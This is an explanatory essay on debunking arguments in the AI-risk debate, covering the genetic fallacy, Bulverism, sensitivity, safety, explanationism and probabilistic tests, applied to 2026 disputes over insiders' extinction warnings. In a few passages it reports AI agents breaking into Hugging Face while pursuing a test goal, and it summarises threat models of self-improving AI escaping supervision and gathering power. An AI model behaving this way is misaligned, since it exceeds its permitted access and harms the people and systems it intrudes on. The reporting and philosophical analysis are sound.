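# Debunking arguments about AI risk beliefs

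## What a debunking argument about AI risk claims

A debunking argument is an argument that a belief deserves less confidence because of what caused people to hold it. Philosophers have used such arguments against belief in God, moral beliefs and mathematical beliefs. Both sides use them in the debate over whether artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe. Some critics trace the fear of catastrophe to religion, ideology or marketing, while others trace confidence in AI to profit or professional pride.

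These explanations became prominent in the autumn of 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at the AI companies OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reported that his post had received more than 125 million views. Many critics responded by explaining why people in AI hold this fear, and said less about whether the forecast was right. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) took the warnings to mean that insiders consider their own work supremely important and want unprecedented investment in it. Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, spoke of a "doomsday cult". The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, called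 extinction a story that the AI industry has imposed.

Here, a pessimist is someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is a serious possibility, and an optimist is someone who thinks it is very unlikely. An optimist in this sense may still dislike the technology. Jacobin, for example, complains that talk of extinction distracts from damage AI is already doing.

### The arguments about AI itself

First-order arguments are about AI itself rather than the people who hold views on it. Pessimists start from the fact that OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to build AI that can do the work of AI researchers and so improve itself. Such a system might gain abilities faster than people can supervise it, and might become able to break into any computer and gather money and power. The outcome would then depend on its goals. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment, which means making an AI system's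 goals match what people intend. He wrote that "we do not yet have a plan" for aligning a superintelligence and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%, according to International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. Neither he nor Coxon thinks that current models could kill all humans. But pessimists see a warning in a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into the AI company Hugging Face while pursuing a goal in a test.

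Sceptics dispute several of these steps. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* describes self-improving AI as a research goal that the companies may not reach, and percentages like Hubinger's as guesswork. TechCentral.ie's *AI doom threats obscure the reality of our hacky computer systems* goes further, arguing that large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, have no mind and so cannot decide to wipe anyone out. It argues that the danger lies in people who use them to run or design weapons. Townhall's *Palantir CTO Shyam Sankar Says AI Doomerism Is Silicon Valley's Science-Fiction Fantasy* (2026) argues that the real risks, such as fraud, deepfakes and hacking, are concrete problems that existing law can often handle. The two sides also disagree about what happened in the July incident. Coxon said that the agents acted entirely of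 their own accord, while TechCentral.ie attributed the break-in to software imitating hacker games and to poor security.

None of these disputes can be settled by examining anyone's motives. Coxon's motives for expecting self-improvement to outrun supervision do not affect whether it would, and existing law may be adequate or inadequate regardless of who profits from the claim that it is adequate.

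### Two premises and a conclusion

Korman (2019), in *Debunking arguments*, describes a debunking argument as one that moves from a premise about what does or does not explain a belief to a negative assessment of the belief's standing. Korman finds such arguments in debates about colour, free will, mathematics and religion, among others. *Genealogy of Belief*, a set of lecture notes by Srinivasan (2015), gives a similar definition and lists opposing views as targets. Some philosophers use evolution to debunk theism, and others use it to debunk naturalism, the view that nothing exists beyond nature.

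It helps to split the argument into two premises, as Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, does. The causal premise is a claim about what produced the belief. The epistemic premise is the claim that a belief produced in that way is not a good guide to the truth. Applied to the marketing explanation, the form looks like this:

- Causal premise: AI companies warn of extinction because the warnings make their products look powerful and attract investors.
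- Epistemic premise: companies with that motive would issue the warnings whether or not the danger was real.
- Conclusion: anyone who fears extinction because the companies warn of it should be less confident.

A critic can easily stop after the causal premise and leave the audience to infer that the cause undermines the belief. That is a serious gap, because many causes don't. A doctor's fee is part of the reason she examines a patient, but it doesn't make her diagnosis less reliable. Philosophers also disagree about what makes a cause a bad guide to the truth. On one proposal that Srinivasan discusses, the test is whether the person would have held the belief even if it were false.

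A debunking argument concludes that people should be less confident in a belief about AI risk, not that the belief is false. Suppose a woman believes that her well contains arsenic because a test kit turned red. Her neighbour then tells her that this batch of kits turns red in any water. This news is an undercutting defeater, which is information that removes the support for a belief without being evidence that the belief is false. It should return her confidence to what it was before she used the kit, whereas a laboratory analysis that found no arsenic would be evidence that her belief is false.

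Suppose that one in five wells in her district contains arsenic, and that a sound kit turns red for 90% of contaminated wells and 10% of clean ones. A red result from a sound kit is then nine times as probable if the well is contaminated as if it is clean. This figure is called the likelihood ratio, and a ratio of nine raises the probability of arsenic from 20% to about 69%. A kit that always turns red has a likelihood ratio of one, so its result leaves the probability at 20% rather than lowering it to zero. That may well be high enough for her to stop drinking the water.

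The epistemic premise in the marketing argument is, in effect, that a company's warning is like the faulty kit. If so, a person whose fear rested on the warning should return to whatever she thought before she heard it. But if her fear rests on the argument about self-improvement, she has as much reason for it as before, just as the woman would still have good evidence of arsenic if she already had a laboratory report that found it.

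### The genetic fallacy and Bulverism

Kahane discusses a suggestion that Karl Marx's views on alienation, roughly the estrangement of workers from their work, came from an agonising skin disease that is said to cause self-loathing. Kahane argues that even if the diagnosis is correct, it casts no doubt on Marx's claims. Anyone who wants to reject them has to find flaws in the reasons Marx gave. Doubting the claims because of the disease would be an example of the genetic fallacy, which means treating a belief's origin as if it settled whether the belief is true.

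Kahane objects to a pattern, common in parts of the humanities and social sciences, in which an author guesses at a surprising cause of a view, treats the guess as established, and then declares the view discredited. An author who argues this way has not supported the causal premise and usually has not stated an epistemic premise. Kahane does not conclude that the origins of a view never matter.

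C. S. Lewis named a related vice, Bulverism, in a 1940s essay later collected in *God in the Dock*. A Bulverist assumes that an opponent is wrong and then explains why he came to be wrong. Lewis's imaginary inventor of the practice, Ezekiel Bulver, hears his father maintain, when Ezekiel is five, that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother replies that his father says so because he is a man, and Ezekiel concludes that refutation is unnecessary in argument. Bulverism differs from the genetic fallacy in that the Bulverist assumes the error from the start instead of inferring it from the belief's origin.

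Lewis contrasts this with the case of a man who finishes his accounts and believes that he has a large balance at the bank. An observer who suspects wishful thinking cannot find out whether the man is right by studying his psychology, and has to work through the sum. If the arithmetic is right, the man's wishes are irrelevant, and if it is wrong, they may help to explain the mistake. In probability terms, the checked sum screens off the wishes, meaning that they give no further evidence about the balance. A prover's reputation is likewise uninformative once the proof has been checked.

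Lewis also poses a dilemma for the debunkers of his day, chiefly followers of Freud and Marx, who held that hidden desires or class interests "taint" thought. If all thought is tainted, so are Freudianism and Marxism. If tainted thoughts can still be true, their opponents' thoughts may be true as well. If only some thoughts are tainted, Lewis insists on testing the arguments to find out which. Srinivasan sees a similar risk of self-defeat in modern debunking arguments, which may undermine the debunker's own premises about knowledge.

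Lewis's case is strong against Bulver but weaker against a careful debunker, who claims only that a tainted thought lacks support, not that it is false. His bank balance example is also unusually easy, because anyone with the ledger can do the sum. Nobody can yet check a prediction of AI catastrophe that way, because the event lies in the future and informed people reject different steps of the reasoning. Readers who cannot check the reasoning have to rely partly on other people's judgement, and it is then fair to ask what shaped that judgement.

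Sceptics about AI catastrophe can avoid Bulverism without conceding anything. TechCentral.ie gives Coxon the benefit of the doubt, because extreme worries are no sign of being wrong, and then argues about what language models can do. These claims may be mistaken, but they address AI rather than Coxon's reasons for worrying.

### The explanations on offer

Critics have explained pessimism in five main ways:

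- Religion: technologists without a faith have put AI in the place of God and taken over the apocalypse with it.
- Ideology: effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out rationally how to do the most good, has taught AI researchers to expect disaster.
- Projection: people attribute to machines the appetite for power that they know from human beings.
- Marketing: a product that could end the world sounds like one worth buying or investing in.
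- Paid worry: warning about AI brings media appearances, book deals and jobs at campaign groups.

Explanations of optimism run along similar lines:

- Profit: companies that need fast growth to justify their valuations have a reason to find the risks small.
- Career: a researcher's salary, shares and standing depend on the work going ahead.
- Pride in one's work: people are slow to believe that something they have built well could do great harm.
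- Faith in progress: some people trust technology to repair a broken world, a hope that Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, describes as a techno-utopian dream.

Several of these causes can produce either belief. The Korea Daily's *AI Doomsday* (2026) covered a debate between a former bishop and the religion scholar Beth Singler, who finds the pattern of apocalypse and salvation in hopes for a superintelligence as well as in fears of one. Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race* (2026) applies the religious explanation to the race to build AI. International Business Times Australia's *Palantir CTO Says AI Researchers Are Taking Up Smoking* reported that Sankar himself has criticised utopian faith in a "machine god" along with the prophecies of doom, and noted that his own company is a prominent beneficiary of the AI boom. Pride can also produce either belief.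 Ball thinks it feeds the fear, because the industry implies that AI is so dangerous precisely because geniuses made it.

Lewis remarked that everyone can play Bulver's game all day long, and the two lists support his point. If a cause would produce hope in one person and dread in another regardless of the facts about AI, pointing to it weakens both beliefs equally and doesn't help us choose between them.

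### Insincerity, failed predictions and dangerous policies

Debunking arguments are often mixed with accusations of dishonesty. President Trump called the warnings a "hoax", according to The Free Press Journal's *'Attempted Coup'*. But a debunking argument explains why someone holds a belief, and a hoaxer doesn't hold the belief he spreads. The marketing explanation is ambiguous because it could mean that an executive who warns of extinction is lying, or that he is sincere but biased, having come to believe in the risk because the belief suits the company. In November 2025, according to the French article *Le directeur technique de Palantir affirme que le catastrophisme autour de l'IA*, Sankar said that secular people in Silicon Valley were filling the gap left by God, which implies sincere belief, and also that doom was a fundraising device, which people could use without believing in it.

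What counts as an answer to a critic depends on the charge. Coxon insisted that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". If he is right, the charge of lying fails, but a critic can still hold that an ideology formed his belief. Big Technology instead disputes the causal premise, arguing that the warnings would be a massive failure as marketing because they invite pauses and hearings that could hurt the companies just when they need growth. A milder version of the charge survives that reply. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, holds that extinction warnings can double as a sales pitch, and a true warning could do that too.

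The claim that similar predictions have failed before differs from a debunking argument. Ball (2026) makes both arguments in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, claiming that most predictions by people in AI have been wrong and that working in the industry makes them less reliable commentators. Only the second claim concerns what causes their beliefs. The record of error would count against the forecasters even if nobody knew why they erred. How much it counts depends on the reference class, the group of past cases used to set a base rate for a new case. Missed dates for human-level AI, failed prophecies of the end of the world and past warnings about dangerous technologies would give three different rates. A poor record can support an epistemic premise, but someone still has to show that it comes from the right reference class.

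Finally, a belief can be true even if acting on it is dangerous. A former advocate of longtermism, the view that shaping the far future is a top moral priority, wrote in Truthdig's *'Before It's Too Late, Buddy'* that wide acceptance of the view would end in catastrophe. The same article carries the label "apocalypse cult", which suggests how the belief arose, but the forecast of catastrophe is about the belief's consequences and needs separate evidence. Newport, in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, rejects the forecast of superintelligence but still wants intervention against the companies that believe it. The economist Tyler Cowen, in an argument that The Free Press Journal mentions, doubts that slowing AI down would make it safer, and a person who accepts Hubinger's 10% could agree with him.

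## When the origin of a belief counts against it

### Discovery and justification

For much of the twentieth century, many philosophers held that the origin of a belief has no bearing on whether anyone should accept it. Ward (2010), in *The Value of Genetic Fallacies*, traces this consensus back at least to 1938, when Hans Reichenbach published his distinction between the context of discovery (how someone came to think of a claim) and the context of justification (the case for accepting it). The standard example is the chemist August Kekulé, who dreamt of a snake eating its own tail and came to believe that the benzene molecule is a ring. He later confirmed the idea by experiment. Objecting that the idea came from a dream would not have answered his experimental evidence.

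Reichenbach had a personal reason to want the distinction. Srinivasan's *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking* (2019) recounts that the Nazis condemned theories of "Jewish origin", including his, and that he wrote his book in Istanbul after losing his post in Berlin. She adds that if he was right, this history is of no philosophical interest.

The philosopher Richard Joyce devised a case that is hard to reconcile with the strict separation. Suppose one pill makes people believe Napoleon won the Battle of Waterloo, and another makes them believe he lost. A man who has always believed Napoleon lost discovers that someone once slipped him the pill for that belief. Joyce thinks this should weaken his confidence in it, and most readers agree. The belief is true, but the man no longer has a reason to trust it.

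McBrayer (2018), in *The Epistemology of Genealogies*, discusses the pill and concludes that there is no such thing as a genetic fallacy, because origins are sometimes relevant. For McBrayer, their relevance depends largely on whether the cause of a belief is also the evidence for it. Kekulé's dream caused his belief, but his evidence came from the laboratory. If a driver thinks her tank is full because the gauge reads "full", the reading is both the cause of her belief and her evidence for it, so she loses her reason if she learns that the wire to the gauge is cut. If she learns instead that the factory fitted the float wrongly, so that the gauge reads "full" when the tank is empty, she also gains a reason to think the tank is empty. An origin can therefore sometimes be evidence that a belief is false. But to show this for a belief about AI, a critic would have to show that profit or a religious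 upbringing makes people reliably wrong about AI, which is much harder than showing that it makes them careless.

McBrayer also holds that a cause outside the evidence has no bearing if it produces true and false beliefs equally often. The pill seems to be such a cause, yet it matters, probably because the man had been treating his confidence as evidence, assuming he had learned the fact from a teacher or a book. People also treat a strong feeling that AI is dangerous, or that it is harmless, as evidence.

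### Illusions and errors

Sigmund Freud, in *The Future of an Illusion* (1927), distinguished an illusion from an error. An error is a false belief, such as Aristotle's belief that vermin grow out of dung. An illusion is a belief motivated largely by a wish, and it may turn out to be true. A middle-class girl who believes a prince will come and marry her has an illusion, even though this has happened to a few girls.

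Freud called religion an illusion because a kindly God and an afterlife are just what people would wish for. Egeland (2022), in *The Epistemology of Debunking Argumentation*, takes Freud's point to be that a wish may lead someone to believe something but isn't the kind of reason that supports a belief.

Freud's idea of an illusion, a belief driven by a wish, fits optimism about AI more easily than pessimism, since few people want a machine to kill them. A critic who calls the fear an illusion in this sense has to find a hidden wish behind it, such as the wish to live at the most important moment in history, and show that pessimists have it.

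### The case that origins often matter

Maarten Boudry, a philosopher of science, goes further than McBrayer in *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy*, published on the Blog of the APA. He starts with a case where a belief's origin is irrelevant. Scientists in Nazi Germany were among the first to link smoking to cancer, Hitler gave money to the research, and the tobacco industry later used this history against smoking bans. The history doesn't matter because overwhelming independent evidence shows that smoking is harmful.

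Boudry concludes that a belief's history is irrelevant only when there is rock-solid independent evidence for the belief. Few beliefs have such evidence. If a friend claims that the CIA is tapping his phone and we then learn that he suffers from persecutory delusions, we stop taking the claim seriously, even though the CIA could still be listening. Similarly, when people at a séance see a glass move across a Ouija board and spell out words, psychologists explain it by tiny muscle movements that the participants don't notice. This explanation doesn't strictly rule out spirits, but it leaves little reason to believe in them.

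Neither optimists nor pessimists about AI have evidence of that kind, so Boudry's standard allows critics to question the origins of both views. But many beliefs fall between his extremes, with support that is respectable but disputed. The friend in his example has only a suspicion. If he took a listening device out of his phone, someone would have to examine the device, even if he had delusions. Boudry also goes too far when he writes that cognitive science explains why belief in God seems so compelling "despite its falsity". The explanation can't show that the belief is false, and by assuming that it is, he comes close to Lewis's Bulverist.

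### Off-track processes

The origin of a belief counts against it only in some cases. *Genealogical Defeat and Ontological Sparsity* illustrates the difference with a person who seems to remember eating a durian for breakfast. In one version, a friend saw her eat it. In the other, the friend saw her take a drug that reliably causes vivid false memories of eating unusual fruit. She learns what caused her belief in both versions, but only learning about the drug should make her give up the belief. Philosophers have proposed several rival criteria for telling such cases apart.

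In *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, Kahane proposes that a belief's origin counts against it only if the belief comes from an "off-track process", meaning one that doesn't track the truth about the belief's subject. The idea goes back to antiquity, when Xenophanes remarked that the Greeks gave their gods human bodies because the Greeks were human, and that horses, if they could draw, would draw gods like horses. The Greeks would have imagined human-looking gods out of narcissism, whatever the gods, if there were any, looked like.

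The difficulty is deciding which process produced the belief. Some psychologists think that belief in gods is a by-product of a mental mechanism for detecting agents, which makes us suspect that someone is there when we hear a rustle in the bushes. McBrayer points out that this mechanism is quite reliable if we count all its results, because we are usually right when we think another person is near, but very unreliable if we count only its results about unseen beings such as fairies, goblins and trolls. Philosophers call this difficulty the generality problem. It also arises for the claim that pessimists project a human appetite for power onto machines. Attributing goals works well with people and badly with storms, and pessimists and their critics disagree about which an advanced AI system would resemble.

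### Sensitivity and safety

One way to make "tracking the truth" more precise is to ask whether the person would still hold the belief if it were false. If they would not, the belief is called sensitive. *You just believe that because* (White 2010) gives a counterexample to the idea that a justified belief must be sensitive. A jury has fingerprints, eyewitnesses and the defendant's DNA on the murder weapon, and it rightly rejects the theory that someone planted all the evidence. If that theory were true, the jurors would have seen the same evidence and still rejected it, so their belief that the evidence wasn't planted is insensitive even though it is justified.

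Others ask whether the belief is safe, meaning that the person could not easily have been mistaken. Egeland objects with the case of a girl who asks her mother where babies come from. The mother had planned to talk about storks but, to her own surprise, tells the truth. The girl could easily have ended up with a false belief, but she is surely justified in believing her mother.

The test can also fail in the opposite direction. In *An Explanationist Account of Genealogical Defeat*, Korman and Locke (2021) describe Fred, who believes Fermat's Last Theorem, a claim about whole numbers, because he remembers a mathematician friend saying that someone had proved it. He then learns that his informant was really one of Fermat's descendants, who know nothing of mathematics, promote the theorem for profit, always convince the people they target, and had targeted him. Fred should now give up the belief,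 but it still looks safe to him. He thinks the theorem is true, a true theorem couldn't have been false, and the descendants were bound to convince him, so as he sees it he could not easily have been wrong. Korman and Locke say that similar cases cause trouble for sensitivity.

### Explanationism and the problem of forecasts

Korman and Locke prefer explanationism, the view that an origin undermines a belief when it shows that the belief has no suitable connection to the facts. Their main example is Nysha, who believes there are monarch butterflies in Namibia because she read it in a book. She then learns that the author made everything up, having never visited Namibia, read about it, or spoken to anyone who had been there. There may well be monarchs in Namibia, but nothing about Namibian butterflies explains why the book mentions them, so Nysha should drop the belief.

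The obvious rule, that a belief is justified only if the fact it is about helps to explain it, would exclude every forecast. Tomorrow's sunrise has not happened yet, so it can't be among the causes of anyone's expecting it today. We would have to give up that expectation, along with every weather forecast and every prediction about AI, hopeful or gloomy. Joyce has defended a similar rule, that a belief loses its justification once we have a complete explanation of it that nowhere assumes it is true. That rule has the same problem. Psychology could completely explain someone's belief that they will go to work tomorrow without showing anything wrong with it. A critic who says that psychology completely explains the fear of AI catastrophe has therefore not yet shown anything wrong with that fear.

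Philosophers have tried to repair the rule by allowing a belief and the fact it concerns to have a common cause. For example, the earlier positions and motions of the sun and the earth help to explain both tomorrow's sunrise and our expecting it. But Korman and Locke show that a common cause is not enough. In their example, a mad neuroscientist who knows no physics, but likes the sound of the words, gives Jack a disposition to believe that there is a streak in a cloud chamber whenever he hears that a proton has passed through it. Protons leave such streaks, so when Jack hears about a proton, the proton causes both the streak and his belief. But he should distrust the belief once he learns where his disposition came from.

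Korman and Locke conclude that the facts behind a belief must support it, given everything else the person ought to accept. Past sunrises support the belief that the sun will rise tomorrow. The words in Nysha's book would normally support a belief about butterflies, but not once she knows that the author made them up.

Korman and Locke add one more refinement to handle the case of a woman who sees a switch labelled "lights" in the "on" position and concludes that the lights in her room are on. She then learns that the switch belongs to another room. The lights in her room help explain her belief, because without them she couldn't have seen the switch, but they were not her reason for it. Korman and Locke therefore consider only the facts that a person treats as reasons. If she isn't entitled to think that those facts support her belief, the belief is no longer justified unless she has other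 grounds.

This version can handle forecasts, since the reasons for a forecast lie in the past and present. The sensitivity test needs a similar adjustment. A meteorologist who predicts rain because a front is approaching would have made the same prediction even if the front had been going to veer away in the last hour. We can't fault her for that, but we could if she would also have predicted rain under a clear sky with no front. So we should ask whether a forecaster would have predicted something else if the evidence available today had been different. For AI risk, that means asking whether a pessimist would worry less if AI systems had behaved well in every test so far, and whether an optimist would worry more if they had behaved badly.

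Korman and Locke admit that their account may look trivial, as though it only required people's reasons to be good ones. They reply that learning a belief's origin can change both what someone is entitled to regard as her reasons and whether those reasons are good. Even so, a debunker cannot apply their criterion without answering first-order questions about AI, such as whether progress in AI research supports a forecast of catastrophe.

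### Irrelevant influences

The philosopher G. A. Cohen acknowledged that he accepted a distinction in the philosophy of language partly because he had studied at Oxford rather than Harvard. Philosophers call this an irrelevant influence, because where he studied has nothing to do with whether the distinction is sound. Much the same is true of people who fear AI because of the friends they made at college, or who are unworried because their first job was at a chip company.

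Such beliefs may still be justified. Egeland observes that someone raised by flat-earthers would believe that the earth is flat, and that this casts no doubt on our belief that it is round. Schechter, in *Etiological Debunking Beyond Belief*, adds that he holds many beliefs about the city of Providence only because he became interested in philosophy and found a job there. That interest has no connection with the truth of those beliefs, but he learned them by living there. White separates the causes of a belief from the grounds for it, and an irrelevant cause can easily lead a person to good grounds.

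Katia Vavova takes a middle position. According to Egeland, she argues that evidence of an irrelevant influence is sometimes evidence of error. Suppose a woman learns that she would have been less worried about AI at a different company. On Vavova's view, this gives her a reason to doubt herself only if it also suggests that she has made a mistake, for example because her colleagues never hear the objections. Schechter proposes that learning a belief's origin undermines the belief by ruling out the plausible explanations of how it could have been correct.

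Srinivasan doubts that debunkers can justify even this much without circular reasoning. She considers safety their best hope, and imagines a critic who tells her that she is a feminist only because of leftist teaching, and that with a different education she would have believed the opposite. She replies that she doesn't simply believe what she was taught, and that she reflected on women's experiences with the help of feminist theory. The critic objects that this answer takes feminism for granted, but his own description of her method takes for granted that she is unjustified. There is no neutral description of the method, so nobody can settle whether it is safe without first taking sides. A dispute over whether a pessimist "follows the research" or "repeats what his friends think" has the same structure.

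Srinivasan still grants debunking some force. A person who keeps her belief after learning how contingent it is must think she was lucky in the influences that shaped her. This can be reasonable. We are lucky to have been born after Darwin. William Paley, who died before Darwin was born, understandably mistook apparent design in nature for real design, but he would probably have changed his mind if he had seen Darwin's evidence. It is less comfortable to claim such luck when equally sincere people who know the same evidence still disagree.

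She also describes how tracing the origins of ideas can reveal their effects and whose power they help maintain, which is a separate question from whether they are justified. The historian Samuel Moyn argues, for instance, that talk of human rights has helped legitimize Western intervention. Jacobin's complaint that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms is partly of this kind. The complaint may be a good one, but it isn't a reason to change one's estimate of the danger.

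### When the argument applies to the debunker

Debunkers' beliefs have origins too. Srinivasan notes that philosophers are much more likely to accept the safety principle if they trained at Oxford in recent years. If an accident of education is enough to undermine moral and religious beliefs, it also undermines belief in the safety principle, and the debunker can no longer rely on that principle. She thinks any other principle would face the same problem. The debunker's conclusion might still be true, but he could give his opponents little reason to accept it.

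*Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* raises a related problem in ethics. Some philosophers use evolution to discredit the moral beliefs they dislike and keep the rest. Kahane argues that this selective use is incompatible with a broader argument that evolution discredits all evaluative beliefs. He adds that even someone who could resist the broader argument would have to revise far more of their evaluative beliefs than the selective debunkers intend.

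Some sceptics about religion reply that science and common sense can answer such doubts but religion cannot. *Evolutionary debunking arguments against theism, reconsidered* (Jong and Visala, 2014) examines this reply critically. The most natural answer for science is to point to its successful predictions. Neither side of the AI debate can point to a completed test of its central forecast.

A critic who dismisses pessimists because their circle taught them to expect disaster must, by the same reasoning, dismiss his own attitude, which he also learned in some circle, perhaps a newsroom or an investment firm. This objection is much weaker against a narrow charge. We can doubt the man with persecutory delusions without doubting ourselves, because most people don't have his condition. Likewise, a journalist who shows that a company hid unfavourable test results relies on documents and needs no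 general theory that interests corrupt thought. A careful debunker therefore names a specific fault and checks that he doesn't share it. That check is hard to do honestly, and the philosophers Nathan Ballantyne and Thomas Kelly have written about how people go wrong when they accuse others of bias.

### Three routes from values to belief

People on both sides claim that their opponents' values determine what they believe about AI. Values, which here include interests and wishes as well as moral commitments, can influence a belief in three ways, some of which count against the belief more than others.

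Someone's values can influence which question they study without making their answer unreliable. Schechter once looked in his fridge because he was hungry and noticed that the bulb had burned out. His hunger helped cause his belief about the bulb, but only by leading him to look. Hitler's dislike of smoking likewise influenced what German scientists studied, and smoking does cause cancer. A researcher who studies deception by AI systems because she is afraid of them can still find out whether they deceive, and her fear is no reason to distrust her answer. Fear may still distort the answer to the larger question of how dangerous AI is. If frightened donors pay for fifty studies of how AI could go wrong and nobody pays for studies of how well engineers can fix the faults, each study may be sound while the literature as a whole gives a lopsided impression.

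Values can also skew the evidence. Suppose a team runs 50 tests on a model and it misbehaves in two of them. A pessimist publishes the two failures and an optimist publishes the 48 successes. Both reports are accurate, but anyone who has drawn a conclusion from one of them should become less confident on learning how its author selected the results. Once a reader has all 50 results, the author's motive for leaving some out no longer matters. Bias in one's own search for evidence is harder to correct, because people may not know what they failed to look for.

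Finally, values can distort the conclusion someone draws from the evidence. Someone with all fifty results may dismiss the two failures as minor early problems or treat them as the first signs of disaster, depending on what she hoped to find. Turri, in *Believing For a Reason*, describes a juror who has excellent evidence that the defendant is guilty but believes it because a coin came up heads. In Schechter's terms, she has good grounds for her belief but doesn't base it on them. Her verdict is no guide for anyone who missed the trial, but another juror who heard the evidence can ignore the coin and convict. A distorted conclusion therefore does more harm to people who have to take someone's word for it than to people who can follow the reasoning themselves.

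A motive that could have biased a conclusion may not have done so. *Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy* argues that a purely causal explanation of moral beliefs will be incomplete if people formed them partly by recognizing good reasons, just as a purely causal explanation of competent mathematics would be. Likewise, an engineer's financial interest in AI will not fully explain their beliefs about its risks if their understanding of AI helped to produce those beliefs.

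### The founder and the former church member

We can apply the criteria to two invented people, Clara and Joel. Clara founded an AI company, and nearly all her wealth depends on AI being safe. She thinks an AI catastrophe is very unlikely. Joel grew up in a church that expected the world to end within his lifetime. He left the church at twenty and now expects AI to kill everyone.

| Criterion | Clara | Joel |
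|---|---|---|
| Strict separation of discovery and justification | Her wealth is irrelevant | His upbringing is irrelevant |
| Freud's illusion | Likely, since she wants AI to be safe, though she may be right | Unlikely, unless part of him still longs for the end |
| Off-track process | Off-track if she believes what pays, on-track if she judges by how her systems behave | Off-track if he has kept the church's timetable, on-track if he follows the research |
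| Sensitivity, adjusted for forecasts | Fails if she would have explained away bad test results | Fails if he would have expected the end whatever the tests showed |
| Safety | Doubtful if she would believe whatever suited any company she ran | Doubtful if any confident prophet of doom could have won him over |
| Naive causal test | Fails, like every forecast | Fails, like every forecast |
| Korman and Locke's final version | Passes if the facts she relies on support safety | Passes if the facts he relies on support danger |
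| Irrelevant influence, on Vavova's view | Matters if her wealth is evidence of a mistake | Matters if his upbringing is evidence of a mistake |

Most of these results depend on how Clara and Joel think, which a short biography doesn't tell us. The exceptions are the strict separation, which makes no use of biography, and the naive test, which counts against everyone. For the other results, it would count in Clara's favour if she had once delayed a profitable product because of a worrying test. If Joel had been equally sure, before he heard of AI, that a pandemic or a nuclear war was about to wipe out humanity, that would count against him.

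Their histories could even help them. Clara has a strong reason to find faults before her customers do if her fortune depends on AI really being safe, but not if it depends only on investors thinking it is. Her company also lets her watch AI systems closely. Like the light in the room with the switch, this access makes it possible to see things but isn't itself a reason to believe them. Joel has already abandoned one prophecy of the end of the world, and he may recognise a bad one sooner than people who have never believed in any.

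The three routes distinguish harmless influences from damaging ones. If the church only made Joel curious about how the world might end, it influenced which question he asked, which is harmless. If it led him to read only alarming reports, it skewed his evidence. Clara may have excellent evidence and still reach a biased conclusion, because she would lose so much by admitting a serious danger.

### Going back to the arguments

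Suppose both of them learn all this and decide to re-examine the first-order arguments. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became one of the best-known pessimists about AI, discussed this kind of situation in his 2008 post *The Genetic Fallacy*. He first says that he finds the idea of a genetic fallacy strange, because he doesn't see what could determine how reliable a belief is other than its causes. We trust a move by the chess computer Deep Blue because we understand how its program searches for moves, even though we can't check the search.

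But Yudkowsky also warns against trying to settle technical questions by psychoanalysing the people involved. *The Genetic Fallacy* gives technical arguments priority when they exist. Someone who comes to distrust one of their fundamental sources should doubt every belief that grew from it, without rejecting them all outright, because "reversed stupidity is not intelligence". They should be extremely suspicious if they still believe the source's early suggestions after rejecting it.

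That describes Joel almost exactly. He has rejected his church but kept its most striking teaching, that the end is near, with AI as the new cause. He should set aside his feeling that the end is near, much as the man in Joyce's example should set aside his confidence about Waterloo, and see what he would believe on other grounds. He can ask whether AI could take over the work of AI researchers, whether such a system would have goals that conflict with ours, and whether people would notice in time to correct it. He shouldn't conclude that the world is safe because his pastor thought it was doomed.

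McBrayer compares two people who discover that they have swallowed the Waterloo pill. One is a historian who has studied the Napoleonic wars and toured the battlefield, so the pill hardly affects her justification. The other has never looked into the subject and loses his justification, but he can recover it in five seconds by looking up who won on his phone. Joel can't recover his that quickly. If he studies the arguments and finds them convincing for reasons that don't depend on the church, then his upbringing, like Kekulé's dream, prompted his belief but no longer supports it. If the arguments persuade him only when he already feels that the end is coming, he should give up his certainty.

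Clara's case is harder because she still has her shares. Joel can ask what he would think without the church, and he has lived without it for some years. Clara re-examines the evidence under the same incentive as before, which may lead her back to the same answer even if she makes an honest effort. She can reduce the problem by writing down in advance which test results would change her mind, and by asking people with no stake in the answer to interpret the results. Joel should do this too, since leaving a church doesn't remove every habit it taught him.

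A second look helps most with steps that other people can check, such as whether a model deceived its testers or whether a published argument assumes its conclusion. It helps less with judgements about how quickly AI will improve and how well institutions will respond. On those questions Clara and Joel still have to trust their own sense of what is plausible, which a wish or an old fear could influence.

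## How far a shown motive should move a probability

When a critic shows that an expert had a motive for a forecast about AI, people who rely on that expert need to know how much less to trust the forecast. They can calculate this with probability theory if they have the necessary numbers.

### The probabilistic criterion

In *Debunking Debunking*, Bourget and Mendelovici (2023) propose a test that uses only probabilities. A discovery debunks a person's ground for a belief when it shows her that the ground is no more likely to hold if the belief is true than if it is false. In their example, Carlos hears that Bob got an A in Alice's class and concludes that Bob is a good student. Then he finds out that Alice gives everyone an A. Bob would have got an A whether or not he was a good student, so the grade no longer supports Carlos's conclusion.

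In symbols, p(J | P) is the probability of the ground J if the claim P is true, and p(J | not-P) is its probability if P is false. J supports P only if the first probability is larger than the second, which means that their ratio, the likelihood ratio, is above one. Bourget and Mendelovici point out that this is equivalent to the usual definition in probability theory, where J is evidence for P if learning J makes P more probable.

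The test applies to one ground at a time. Bourget and Mendelovici imagine Gabby, in whom a random cosmic event causes an unshakeable childhood belief that ripe Gala apples are red, before she has seen or heard of one. As an adult she sees plenty of red Gala apples. When she learns about the cosmic event, she loses whatever support her feeling of certainty gave the belief, but keeps the support from the apples. The case is a counterexample to explanationism because the apples justify her belief even though they are no part of why she holds it.

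But Gabby's word, like the verdict of the juror who flipped a coin, gives other people no evidence, because she would have said "red" whatever colour the apples were.

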